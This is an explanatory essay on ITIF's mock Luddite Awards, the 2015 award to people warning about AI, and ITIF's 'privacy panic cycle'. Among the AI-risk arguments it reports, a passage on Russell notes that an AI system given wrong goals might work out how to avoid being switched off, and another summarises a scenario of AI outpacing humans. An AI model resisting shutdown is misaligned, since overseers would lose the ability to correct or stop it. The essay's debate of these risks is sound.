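# ITIF's Luddite Awards and the technology panic cycle

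## The Luddite Awards: how they worked and whom they named

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, created the Luddite Awards, a mock prize, to draw attention to what it judged the year's worst acts against innovation. The public voted for the winner. The first award, for 2014, went to four American states that had stopped the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to buyers. The second, for 2015, went to people who had warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. Between the two rounds, ITIF's Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn published a broader account of how fear of a new technology rises and fades, which they called the "privacy panic cycle". In 2023 ITIF's Center for Data Innovation applied the cycle to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request). Both the awards and the cycle are based on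 the premise that resistance to technology follows a pattern which policymakers can learn to recognise and discount.

### ITIF and its funders

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for twenty years. Castro, one of the two people who drew the panic cycle, took over as president in May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". Its first principles include the beliefs that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that governments should not shield competitors from change but should help the people it displaces.

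ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Most are companies and trade associations, with a few family foundations. The companies include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Uber, the AI developer Anthropic, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and several drug makers. Some had a direct stake in disputes the awards covered: Uber in ride-sharing, Amazon in a French law on book deliveries, and the telecoms companies in broadband rules. But the list is current and gives no amounts, so it can't show who funded ITIF in 2014 and 2015 or whether money influenced a nomination.

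### Two meanings of "Luddite"

The original Luddites were English textile workers. In March 1811 a band of them broke into a knitting manufacturer's shop in Arnold, near Nottingham, and smashed the frames. Attacks spread across northern England. The government sent thousands of soldiers to guard factories, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. Atkinson's awards take their name from Ned Ludd, whom ITIF describes as an Englishman who led the movement. But Djangi (2025), in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, calls him fictitious; the rebels used his name as a pseudonym.

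The writer Richard Conniff, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011), noted that the Luddites attacked only manufacturers who used machines in a way the workers called "fraudulent". *Warding Off General Ludd*, an essay by the librarian and writer Zachary Loeb for the journal boundary 2, quotes the historian E. P. Thompson to similar effect. For Thompson, the quarrel was over the capitalist's freedom "to destroy the customs of the trade", whether by new machinery, the factory system or unrestricted competition that beat down wages. A book review in American Scientist leaves open whether the revolt was a labour action or a protest against technology, but ties it firmly to work and livelihood.

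ITIF uses the word "Luddite" much more broadly. Atkinson's report on the 2014 awards, quoted in GovLoop's *Do You Fear Technology?*, defined a Luddite as someone "who opposes technological change", whether or not that person uses the technology. Being slow to buy a smartphone doesn't count. ITIF calls present-day people, firms and governments that fit this definition "neo-Luddites", and divides them into those who act from economic interest and those who act from ideology. Atkinson wrote that a "general longing for a simpler life from the past" lies behind all of the ideological kind.

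Some people embraced the Luddite name. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and an essay in The Anarchist Library's *The Neo-Luddites* quotes her view that modern technologies are "out of control". ITIF chose its nominees from outside this group, and eleven of the twenty were governments or public agencies.

### Ten nominees and a poll

In *Revenge of the Luddites*, a forerunner of the awards, Atkinson and Ezell (2013) complained of campaigns against smart electricity meters, health information technology and genetically modified food, of the push for net neutrality (the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike), and of writers who blamed machines for unemployment. All five complaints reappeared as nominations for 2014. They also cited the World Values Survey, in which people said whether they thought technology was good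 or bad. The net "good" score was 87 per cent in China and 44 per cent in both the United States and Western Europe. Their next paragraph refers to more Americans seeing technology "as bad than good", but a positive score means the opposite.

For each round, ITIF picked ten nominees, published a report explaining its choices and held an online poll open to anyone. ITIF (2015) announced the first ten nominees on 5 January 2015. Nearly 1,600 people voted, according to HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'*. A month later, ITIF (2015) declared Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas the joint winners, with 34 per cent of the vote. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun owners' lobby, came second with 27 per cent for opposing "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user. The campaign Stop Smart Meters came third with 15 per cent.

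Thirty-four per cent of that poll is about 540 people, all of whom chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. The shortlist, which ITIF drew up alone, mattered more than the vote. ITIF (2015) published the second shortlist on 21 December.

### What the twenty had in common

The table sorts all the nominees by what they did, or tried to do.

| Kind of act | 2014 | 2015 |
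|---|---|---|
| Protecting an established business | Four states blocking Tesla's shops; France stopping Amazon's free delivery of books; New York State cracking down on Airbnb; Virginia and Nevada acting against ride-sharing | Europe, China and others favouring taxis over car-sharing; the US paper industry opposing electronic labelling; Wyoming outlawing citizen science |
| Limiting surveillance or the sharing of personal data | The Electronic Frontier Foundation on health IT | Vermont and other states limiting licence plate readers; California's governor vetoing radio tags in driving licences; Ohio and others restricting red light cameras |
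| Restricting a product on health or safety grounds | Vermont requiring labels on genetically modified food; Stop Smart Meters | Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots"; the Center for Food Safety opposing genetically modified food |
| Regulating networks | Free Press, an advocacy group, lobbying for net neutrality | The Federal Communications Commission's broadband rules |
| Voicing a worry in public | Media and pundits on robots and jobs | People warning of danger from AI |
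| None of these | The NRA on smart guns | |

Seven entries concern protecting somebody's trade, four concern surveillance or personal data, four concern health or safety, and the remaining five concern various other issues. Some of these placements are arguable. New York could say that it was enforcing housing law, opponents of smart meters worried about privacy as well as health, and hostility to red light cameras had a lot to do with fines.

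Very few of those named were motivated by a longing for the past. Atkinson attributed that motive only to ideological Luddites, but many of those didn't share it either. Vermont, for instance, kept its licence plate readers but limited how long police could store the data. *Did These States Help Stifle Innovation in 2015?* (Route Fifty, 2015) gives the limit as 24 hours and reports that ITIF preferred auditing how officers use the data. Vermont and ITIF both accepted the cameras but disagreed about the rules for handling the data.

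Wyoming is the oddest case. A conservation group had sampled streams there and found *E. coli* bacteria at 200 times the legal limit because ranchers let cattle graze beside the water. Fifteen ranchers sued the group for trespass. In 2015 the legislature then made it a crime to collect data about open land, including public land, without permission and with the intention of giving it to a government body. The penalty was up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. *Why Did Wyoming Make It Illegal for Citizen Scientists to Collect Data?* (New, 2016) presents the Center for Data Innovation's objection that a state that wants to shield polluters should weaken its environmental laws openly and leave data collection alone. It is a good argument, but it has almost nothing to do with new technology, since the law applied to people with sample bottles and cameras.

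Loeb explained the first list differently. He argued that ITIF really opposes "any attempt to regulate technology" by a government or a public interest group. His explanation fits Airbnb, ride-sharing, food labels and net neutrality, but it fits the second list less well. In Wyoming ITIF sided with people who were supplying evidence to a regulator, and in the disputes over plate readers, red light cameras and radio tags it defended technology that the state itself uses. The only thing all twenty share is that each stood in the way of a use of technology or data that ITIF favoured. "Neo-Luddite" therefore describes an effect, as ITIF sees it, rather than a movement or a state of mind.

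### Car dealers and medical records

The first award went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas for enforcing rules, some decades old, that barred manufacturers from selling cars directly to consumers. Legislators had written the rules to protect small dealerships, and dealers' associations pressed the states to apply them to Tesla. Atkinson told HuffPost that this was "pure Ludditeism", which he defined as opposing technology that threatens jobs. He then described those responsible as "wealthy car dealers" who "want to prevent competition".

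The second description is accurate, and ITIF had a strong case against the bans because buyers lost a choice so that dealers could keep their margin. But the bans did not restrict electric cars themselves. Anyone in Texas could own a Tesla, and the rule would have applied equally to a manufacturer of petrol cars. If the dealers resemble the Luddites at all, they resemble Thompson's Luddites, who defended the customs of a trade against unrestricted competition.

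The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group concerned with digital technology, had no trade to protect, but ITIF nominated it for its "Opposition to Health IT". The best evidence for that charge is from 2005, when the US government was planning a national network for health records. In joint comments, EFF and World Privacy Forum urged "great caution" and warned of "enormous risks to individual privacy". According to the summary in World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2005), they also wanted the government to build privacy, security and open source technology into the system from the start.

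EFF took the same position in its later guide to medical privacy. It grants that digital records "surely come with special benefits" but complains that the law has fallen behind. The main federal statute on health privacy binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their business partners, but generally not phone apps or genetic testing companies. There were grounds for the worry, as EFF cites a count of 1,118 breaches of medical data between 2005 and 2013, which potentially exposed more than 29 million records. In a later letter, EFF's legislative director, Lee Tien (2022), even asked for public money to modernise health data systems, since many programmes were still faxing patients' charts. ITIF could not have considered that letter, which came seven years after the nomination, but it is consistent with what EFF had written before.

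EFF attached conditions to health IT, so "opposition" is too strong a word. ITIF could fairly reply that conditions take time to meet, and that delay also harms people if shared records save lives, as their supporters maintain. They would then be arguing about how much delay a given safeguard is worth, and calling EFF a Luddite wouldn't help settle that.

### The case for accepting risk

ITIF's nominations rest on an economic argument that innovation is the main source of rising incomes, better health and a cleaner environment. Innovation also produces losers and carries risk, so people who expect to lose, or who fear the risk, have reason to organise against it. If governments give way to them often enough, fewer technologies arrive and incomes grow more slowly for everyone. In its report on the 2015 nominees, ITIF (2015) warned that a society which does not support risk-taking will be "consigned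 to stagnation", and called for "faith in the future". Atkinson and Ezell had conceded that a stable world with few losers "has a certain appeal", but argued that people who choose it should know what they are giving up.

The argument is serious, and it is strongest where a restriction benefits a small group and everyone else loses a little, as with the car dealers. But it can't settle a particular case. Knowing that innovation as a whole raises living standards isn't enough for a legislature to decide whether police should keep licence plate data for a day or a year. ITIF itself qualifies its principle with "almost always", and people argue about the exceptions.

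Loeb also writes that opening a report by declaring innovation the wellspring of human progress assumes what needs proof, though he allows that ITIF may have argued for it better elsewhere. The benefits also fall unevenly, and he names coltan miners, workers who assemble devices, and families living beside dumps of electronic waste as people who see few of them. His central complaint is that ITIF treats innovation as the only good, when it is one of several that a society has to balance. This is an overstatement, because ITIF's current statement of principles says that innovation "should not come at the expense of other goals and values". His complaint is fairer as a description of the awards, whose format has no room for balancing. He is also right that most of the nominees wanted to slow or shape a technology and that few wanted to stop one.

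Lewis Perelman, who had written on innovation for a Commerce Department workshop, criticised the awards from a position closer to ITIF's. In ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, first published in February 2016, he shares ITIF's dislike of exaggerated caution and grants that some alarms are unsupported or "just bogus", including those about genetically modified food, electromagnetic radiation and vaccines. That concession covers the substance of perhaps three of the twenty nominations. He objects to the awards' method, arguing that the honest reply to a mistaken worry is to point out the mistake, which calling the worrier a Luddite does not do. He asks whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the agreement that removed ozone-destroying chemicals from the market, were Luddites too. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* had made a similar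 complaint in 1997, warning that the tag shuts thoughtful sceptics out of policy debates.

ITIF has a partial answer, since it published reasons for every nomination, which readers could check. But the poll and press releases spread the label much more widely than the reasons. Perelman doesn't fully follow his own rule either. He remarks that Atkinson has, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology, which, like calling someone a Luddite, doesn't refute their argument.

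He also thought the awards would backfire. He compared them to the Golden Fleece Award, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock public spending he considered wasteful, often on research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, later argued that fear of such ridicule had discouraged the risk-taking that discovery depends on. Perelman found it ironic that a think tank devoted to innovation would copy the Golden Fleece. He predicted that if the Luddite Awards caught on, opponents would respond with "Frankenstein Awards" for reckless enthusiasts. He said the Luddite Awards had attracted little attention so far. ITIF called the award annual, but only the 2014 and 2015 editions could be traced.

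## The 2015 award to people who warned about AI

After a first award about car dealerships, ITIF gave its second Luddite Award to people who had warned about the long-term dangers of AI, including some of the best-known figures in science and technology. ITIF objected mainly to two open letters published in 2015, whose requests were quite different.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released the first letter in January 2015. On 11 January, the signers included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

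The letter is mild. The signers expected AI to increasingly affect society, thought that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They didn't mention extinction, and they didn't ask anyone to slow down, as the signers of the institute's 2023 letter would. The Future of Life Institute (2015) lists among the signers Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the three founders of the AI company DeepMind; the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun; and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking also signed.

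The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), did call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter, announced on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, defined autonomous weapons as machines that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones didn't count, since humans choose their targets.

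The signers argued that if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow in an arms race, and that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. They also feared a public backlash against AI that would deprive society of its benefits. ITIF shared that fear, but expected the warnings to cause the backlash. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers within a day, and over 11,000 from other people. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

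### The panel in June

Atkinson had already argued with some of these researchers in person, at a panel ITIF held on 30 June 2015 about whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. The speakers were Atkinson, Russell, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*).

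Russell said that AI researchers were driving toward a cliff and hoping to "run out of gas" before they got there, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). But neither he nor Soares wanted the work to stop. In FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares objected that people spent billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable but very little time on making it conform to human goals.

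Atkinson wanted AI research doubled or tripled. According to InsideSources, he told the panel that he supported funding for safety measures, but he rebuked the other speakers for suggesting to politicians and the press "that we could all die". He also accused some of them of advocating Luddism, according to FedScoop. Soares answered that even a five per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity would matter enormously.

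The two sides were close on policy. Both wanted more AI research, with some of it devoted to safety, and ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) records Atkinson agreeing that the safety work should already be under way. He objected to how the other side talked about the danger. If researchers were exaggerating, they could have met that objection by exaggerating less. But someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at five per cent can't say so without frightening some people.

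### The nominations and the vote

On 21 December 2015 ITIF put two entries about AI on its shortlist. One was for "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and ITIF named Musk and Hawking as examples. The other was for advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to Gizmodo, the first nomination was a response to the January letter, and the second to the July letter, a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, and a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School.

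Gizmodo described the January letter as a warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat. The letter's own wording was much milder, referring only to "potential pitfalls". Individual signers had used more alarming language elsewhere. Hawking had said in late 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk had told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that "we are summoning the demon".

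ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of a month-long public vote. It did not publish the number of voters with the result, but if turnout matched the previous year's, 27 per cent would be about 430 people.

In the same announcement, Atkinson asked whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers but said they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI. His example was Musk's remark about the demon, which was over a year old by then and fell outside the award year. He went further in comments to CNET, which ITIF (2016) reproduced. He called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" and said it was "not inappropriate" to ask for safe and responsible development. The problem, he said, was that "their tone scares people."

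Given these concessions, the award depends on a prediction about the warnings' effects. ITIF defines a Luddite as someone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That definition fits advocates of a weapons ban, who wanted to keep a technology out of use, but not Musk and Hawking as signers of the January letter. The case against them has to be that their warnings would hold AI back, whatever they intended, by scaring away money and political support.

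### Russell and Tegmark on who the "Luddites" were

Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied three days after the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers, including many leaders of the field, had signed the two letters, and that ITIF had also called out Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. By ITIF's standard, they added, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would be Luddites too, since these founders of modern computing and control theory had both warned that machines more capable than humans could cause trouble. They said the goal was to keep AI research going by making sure AI stayed beneficial.

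The list of signers is good evidence against the Luddite label but weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because a researcher could sign the January letter without believing that catastrophe was likely or near. Russell and Tegmark also overstated ITIF's position by writing that it considered long-term safety research unnecessary. That doesn't fit what Atkinson had told the June panel.

Andrew Maynard, director of the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, responded in an article for The Conversation, which TechCentral republished. He agreed with ITIF that innovation drives prosperity but thought it had missed "the importance of innovating responsibly". He cited *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2002 European Environment Agency report on asbestos, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, and other products that did great damage after people ignored early warnings. If asking questions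 about such risks made Musk a Luddite, Maynard wrote, "count me in". His examples show the harm that can come from ignoring a correct warning, but not how a policymaker could recognise one in advance, which was the difficulty with AI in 2015.

### Would a weapons ban cost lives?

In the passages Gizmodo quoted, ITIF's Atkinson said that the military "clearly will benefit" from autonomous weapons, because robots would replace soldiers on the battlefield and fewer soldiers would be at risk. He was less certain about civilians, saying it was "possible" to program the weapons to attack only known enemy combatants, which "may even" reduce civilian casualties. On this view, a ban would lead to more deaths among soldiers and possibly among civilians.

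The July letter had already mentioned the point about soldiers, but objected that a country may go to war more readily if fewer of its own people would die. Gizmodo granted that robots could reduce deaths but doubted that they would distinguish fighters from civilians, and pointed out that the enemy would eventually have them too. Atkinson's argument is strongest when only one army has the weapons, whereas the signers were worried about what happens once everyone has them.

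Russell and Tegmark also answered the claim that a ban would harm AI research and American security. Biologists and chemists had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and both sciences continued to flourish. President Richard Nixon had stressed that giving up biological weapons would not weaken the United States. This precedent is a good answer to the worry about research, but it is weaker evidence that states would obey a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter argues that these weapons would be cheap and need no special materials, which would also make them hard to police.

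### "More like a century than a decade"

ITIF's most checkable claim was about timing. It allowed that people could debate whether AI would ever develop "full autonomy", but said it "should not be debatable" that this was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". It was therefore premature, ITIF said, to worry about Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Price quoted the passage at length in the Guardian article *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*.

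Russell and Tegmark replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that the arrival dates AI researchers gave in surveys ranged from "not very far off" to never. Estimates varied similarly at ITIF's own June panel, where, by ITIF's account, speakers put superhuman intelligence 5 to 150 years away.

They also argued that safety research should start early even if advanced AI was far off, because the hardest questions might themselves take decades to answer. They called self-awareness a red herring. Price quoted ITIF's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which machines develop goals incompatible with ours and then "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Russell's concern at the panel didn't depend on machines becoming self-aware. He thought it would be difficult to specify the right goals for a capable system, and that a system with the wrong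 ones might work out how to avoid being switched off.

Five months after the award, Atkinson (2016) wrote in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich". He gave three reasons for doubting that they would match human intelligence: chips were improving more slowly, progress outside deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) was modest, and minds and machines are very different. The second reason turned out to be weak, because deep learning went on to produce today's systems. He added that even human-level machines would stay under control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". But that assumes developers can tell beforehand whether a system is safe, which Russell doubted. Atkinson again asked for more research on making AI safer.

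By 2019 his claim about timing was more cautious. In *Don't Fear AI*, an essay for the European Investment Bank that is mostly about jobs, Atkinson (2019) said that systems able to mimic the human brain fully would exist only in Hollywood scripts "at least for the near future". He also recommended what he called the innovation principle, under which governments should deal with risks as they arise, or let markets do so, and not hold back progress over hypothetical ones. That is sensible advice when mistakes are reversible. But at the 2015 panel Russell had compared AI with climate change and nuclear weapons because he thought its harms might pass a point of no return, in which case governments that waited for the risk to appear would act too late.

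Eleven years after the nomination, "a century" looks badly wrong. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the figure for the best models at about an hour and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Models have since gone well past an hour. AI systems already carry out long pieces of work by themselves, but the tasks measured are largely in software, and models still fail half the time at the measured length. The measure also doesn't test for "intentionality". Atkinson had told the June panel that machines would lack it for "a very long, long time".

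Forecasts of how far AI still has to go vary widely. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. The group presented this as one plausible path and has since revised its dates.

The researcher Ege Erdil was much more sceptical. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, he estimated that AI would be able to take over a remote worker's whole job in about 2045. Even that is only 30 years after ITIF's statement, much closer to a decade than to a century.

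Full autonomy has not arrived, and all of these dates might slip. But ITIF claimed that nobody could reasonably dispute that the wait would be long, and well-informed people do dispute whether it will be a few years or a few decades. None of this settles whether the alarm was justified, since powerful AI could arrive soon without being catastrophic.

### Did the alarm dry up the money?

ITIF's second forecast mattered more because it was the reason for giving the award to people who weren't Luddites. Atkinson wrote that a continued "negative campaign" could "potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI. He reasoned that frightening stories make the public and policymakers less supportive of research and adoption.

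Russell and Tegmark called this the truly unfounded worry. They wrote that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up. They cited $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on keeping AI beneficial. The largest sum they cited was the $1 billion behind OpenAI, a new research company whose backers included Musk. They thought this was arguably the biggest AI funding initiative in history.

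That billion is small compared with later investments in AI. Microsoft alone later committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025) describes a plan by OpenAI and several partners to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres.

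Funding for AI did not dry up, and the money didn't go only to controlling it. But ITIF had said only that the warnings "could potentially" have these effects, and these figures can't show how much more money there might have been without the warnings. The figures also describe private capital, most of it for computing. They don't cover public research grants, which depend more directly on the politicians ITIF was worried about.

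Musk's own case suggests that alarm about a technology can also attract money to it. He feared AI and responded by helping to fund OpenAI, a company that would build it. Gizmodo thought it telling that ITIF had left OpenAI out of its report. Maynard defended Musk against the Luddite label but was uneasy about OpenAI, because Musk was, in effect, responding to the dangers of AI by speeding up its development.

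## The privacy panic cycle of 2015

In *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, released on 10 September 2015, Castro and McQuinn argued that new inventions repeatedly set off privacy fears that rise quickly, peak, and fade as people get used to the invention. If they are right, policymakers who see such a fear rising can expect it to pass, and it is usually safe for them to wait.

### From hype to panic

Castro and McQuinn modelled their curve on the "hype cycle" of Gartner, a consultancy. In Gartner's version, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, and climb back to a plateau as users learn what the technology is good for. ITIF called the panic cycle a corollary of the hype cycle but "far more pernicious", because many people have learned to see through marketing. Unlike Gartner's curve, which settles at a level that reflects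 the technology's real value, ITIF's only falls after its peak and has no branch for a fear that turns out to be correct.

The idea also owes a lot to sociology. In the 1970s the British sociologist Stanley Cohen described "moral panics", in which the mass media present some person, group or condition as a threat to society's values, politicians and bishops take up the cause, and accredited experts offer diagnoses. Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, applied the idea to technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He used "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one used by young people. He also borrowed "threat inflation" from foreign policy studies, where it means elites' attempts to raise more concern about a threat than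 a disinterested analysis would justify. Cohen's point that a panic sometimes leaves lasting changes in law and social policy plays little part in ITIF's version.

Thierer had already described such cycles in *Techno Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011). He listed eight panics since the mid-1980s, from music lyrics to online tracking, and estimated that a new one came along every three to five years. He believed that new panics might crowd out old ones because people and the press can only attend to so much fear at once, though he would have preferred the less cynical explanation that education had ended the old ones. He also admitted that nobody had a way to measure how severe a panic was.

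### The four stages

Castro and McQuinn call the first stage Trusting Beginnings. Few people have the technology yet and hardly anyone worries about it. The stage ends at the Point of Panic, when privacy advocates raise the alarm. In the second stage, Rising Panic, journalists, policymakers and others spread the concern until it reaches the Height of Hysteria.

Consumers then start using the technology. In the third stage, Deflating Fears, they see its benefits and notice that the predicted disaster has not happened. Smaller "micro panics" may interrupt the decline in fear. In the Moving On stage, which follows the Point of Practicality, the vast majority of people no longer believe what the advocates told them, according to ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015).

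ITIF calls those advocates "privacy fundamentalists". The privacy scholar Alan Westin coined the term and used it in surveys to describe members of the public with the strongest privacy concerns. ITIF applied it to campaigning organisations, where it sounds much less neutral.

ITIF says the cycle repeats partly because people forget the last warning by the time a new one comes. Castro and McQuinn also wrote that a professional class now manages privacy risks, and that its members "have a vested interest in inflating the perceived privacy risk" of new technologies because businesses pay them to deal with it.

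Thierer, who spoke at the launch and broadly agreed with the report, thought this charge unfair. In *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he defended the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which he had worked with. Many of the people it trains, he wrote, work inside technology companies, where they put out such fires or prevent them. He also objected that ITIF had lumped many privacy and security groups together when only a small core used extreme language. Another problem with the charge is that a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. The same reasoning would also count against ITIF, which technology companies help to fund.

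Companies can set off a panic themselves. At the launch, Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group, gave the example of the music service Spotify, which had changed its privacy statement without saying why it wanted more access to users' data. Customers were alarmed, but many calmed down once the company explained why.

### What ITIF wanted policymakers to do

ITIF said panics put consumers off useful products. For example, seven in ten people said they wouldn't use Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, because of privacy concerns. ITIF also said panics lead governments to delay or obstruct technologies such as smart meters and electronic identification.

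It advised intervening when there is clear harm to privacy and not legislating against hypothetical harm. Castro particularly warned against following opinion polls. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015), his launch slides, gave the example of a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which cited a survey finding 87 per cent of consumers concerned about the data that smart devices collect. He said he did not want to vilify privacy groups, which help to identify harm, but wanted them to concentrate on harm that had already happened.

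The panellists were less comfortable about governments, and all agreed that government uses of technology need more care. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) records Reed's worry that a government could use the report to justify its own violations of privacy. The panel's caution is in tension with the report, in which Castro and McQuinn urged policymakers not to let "unsubstantiated claims" derail public projects. An identity card is harder to refuse than a product in a shop.

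Thierer mainly criticized Castro and McQuinn for never saying which privacy harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. He admitted that he and others on his side often leave this out too, partly because nobody agrees on what "privacy harm" means. But policymakers can't follow the advice to wait for clear harm without knowing whether, for example, a secret record of somebody's movements is already a harm or becomes one only when that person loses a job because of it.

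### Cameras and transistors

ITIF's favourite example is the Kodak, the portable camera that George Eastman introduced in 1888. Newspapers told readers to "beware the Kodak" and complained of "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers without asking. Most people now carry a camera in their pocket without worrying about it.

Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* recounts how advertisers bought portraits from photographers without the sitters' permission. Elizabeth Peck, a widow in Iowa who never drank, appeared in newspapers across the country endorsing a whiskey. A flour company put the face of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, on 25,000 advertisements that it posted around her home town. She sued, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled that she had no right to privacy under common law. The ruling caused an outcry, and at its next session the state legislature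 banned the use of a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Courts in nearly every other state eventually recognised a similar right.

Some of the fear was accurate, and it led to a law that dealt with part of the problem. Castro and McQuinn are right that the public came to love cameras. By 1905 nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography. But people still needed protection from companies that used their pictures without consent, as the flour company had.

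ITIF's example from the middle of the twentieth century is the transistor, which made electronic devices small enough to hide and raised fears of bugging. In 1963 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that advances in electronic communication were "a great danger to the privacy of the individual", in an opinion quoted in a book excerpt on the history site Bunk. According to an essay in the journal Post45, *The Eavesdroppers*, a study of wiretapping, entered the record of every major congressional hearing on communications privacy from 1959 to 1968. Congress restricted wiretapping and bugging in 1968. The fear of transistors has since faded, but legislators again acted before it did.

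### RFID through the four stages

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags are small chips that identify an object to a nearby reader by radio. At first sight, they fit ITIF's curve better than any other example. In *Radio-Frequency Identification*, Jordan Frith, a professor of communication, traces the technology to the early days of radar and dates wider attention to 1999, when engineers began discussing tags for individual products. The public had little reason to care before then, so that period matches the Trusting Beginnings stage.

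The Point of Panic came in 2003, when CASPIAN, a small group that had campaigned against supermarket loyalty cards without much success, called for a boycott of the clothing company Benetton over its plan to tag garments. Benetton's marketing director said the company was not abandoning its tests but promised to let customers remove the tags, according to eWeek's *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries*. Frith reports that the trial ended. CASPIAN then targeted a Walmart "smart shelf" in Massachusetts that photographed shoppers as they picked up a tagged product, and Walmart chose not to deploy it.

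The advocates' claims were fairly specific. The ACLU's *RFID Position Statement* warned that shops could hide tags in clothes or packaging, that each tag could carry a unique number, and that somebody could link the number to the buyer at the till. In *SPYCHIPS*, a set of slides for an FTC workshop, CASPIAN's founder, Albrecht, said the danger lay in the databases of product details and of retail purchases, and that a manufacturer's own supply-chain database posed no threat to consumers.

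Panic about RFID chips then rose. In 2004 a coalition of 39 groups opposed their use in passports. Protesters targeted the retailer Tesco and the jeans maker Levi's. Some evangelical Christians linked the chips to the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation, and in 2006 the Daily Mail warned in a headline that Britons could be "microchipped like dogs in a decade". At least four American states banned forced chip implants in people.

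*RFID as Big Brother?* (Mark, 2006) reported that a Homeland Security subcommittee had drafted a warning that RFID identity cards would tend to enable the tracking of people's movements unless they had "formidable safeguards". ITIF also took part in the dispute, and its *RFID* (2006) describes a debate in which Atkinson told Albrecht that she had vastly overstated the risks.

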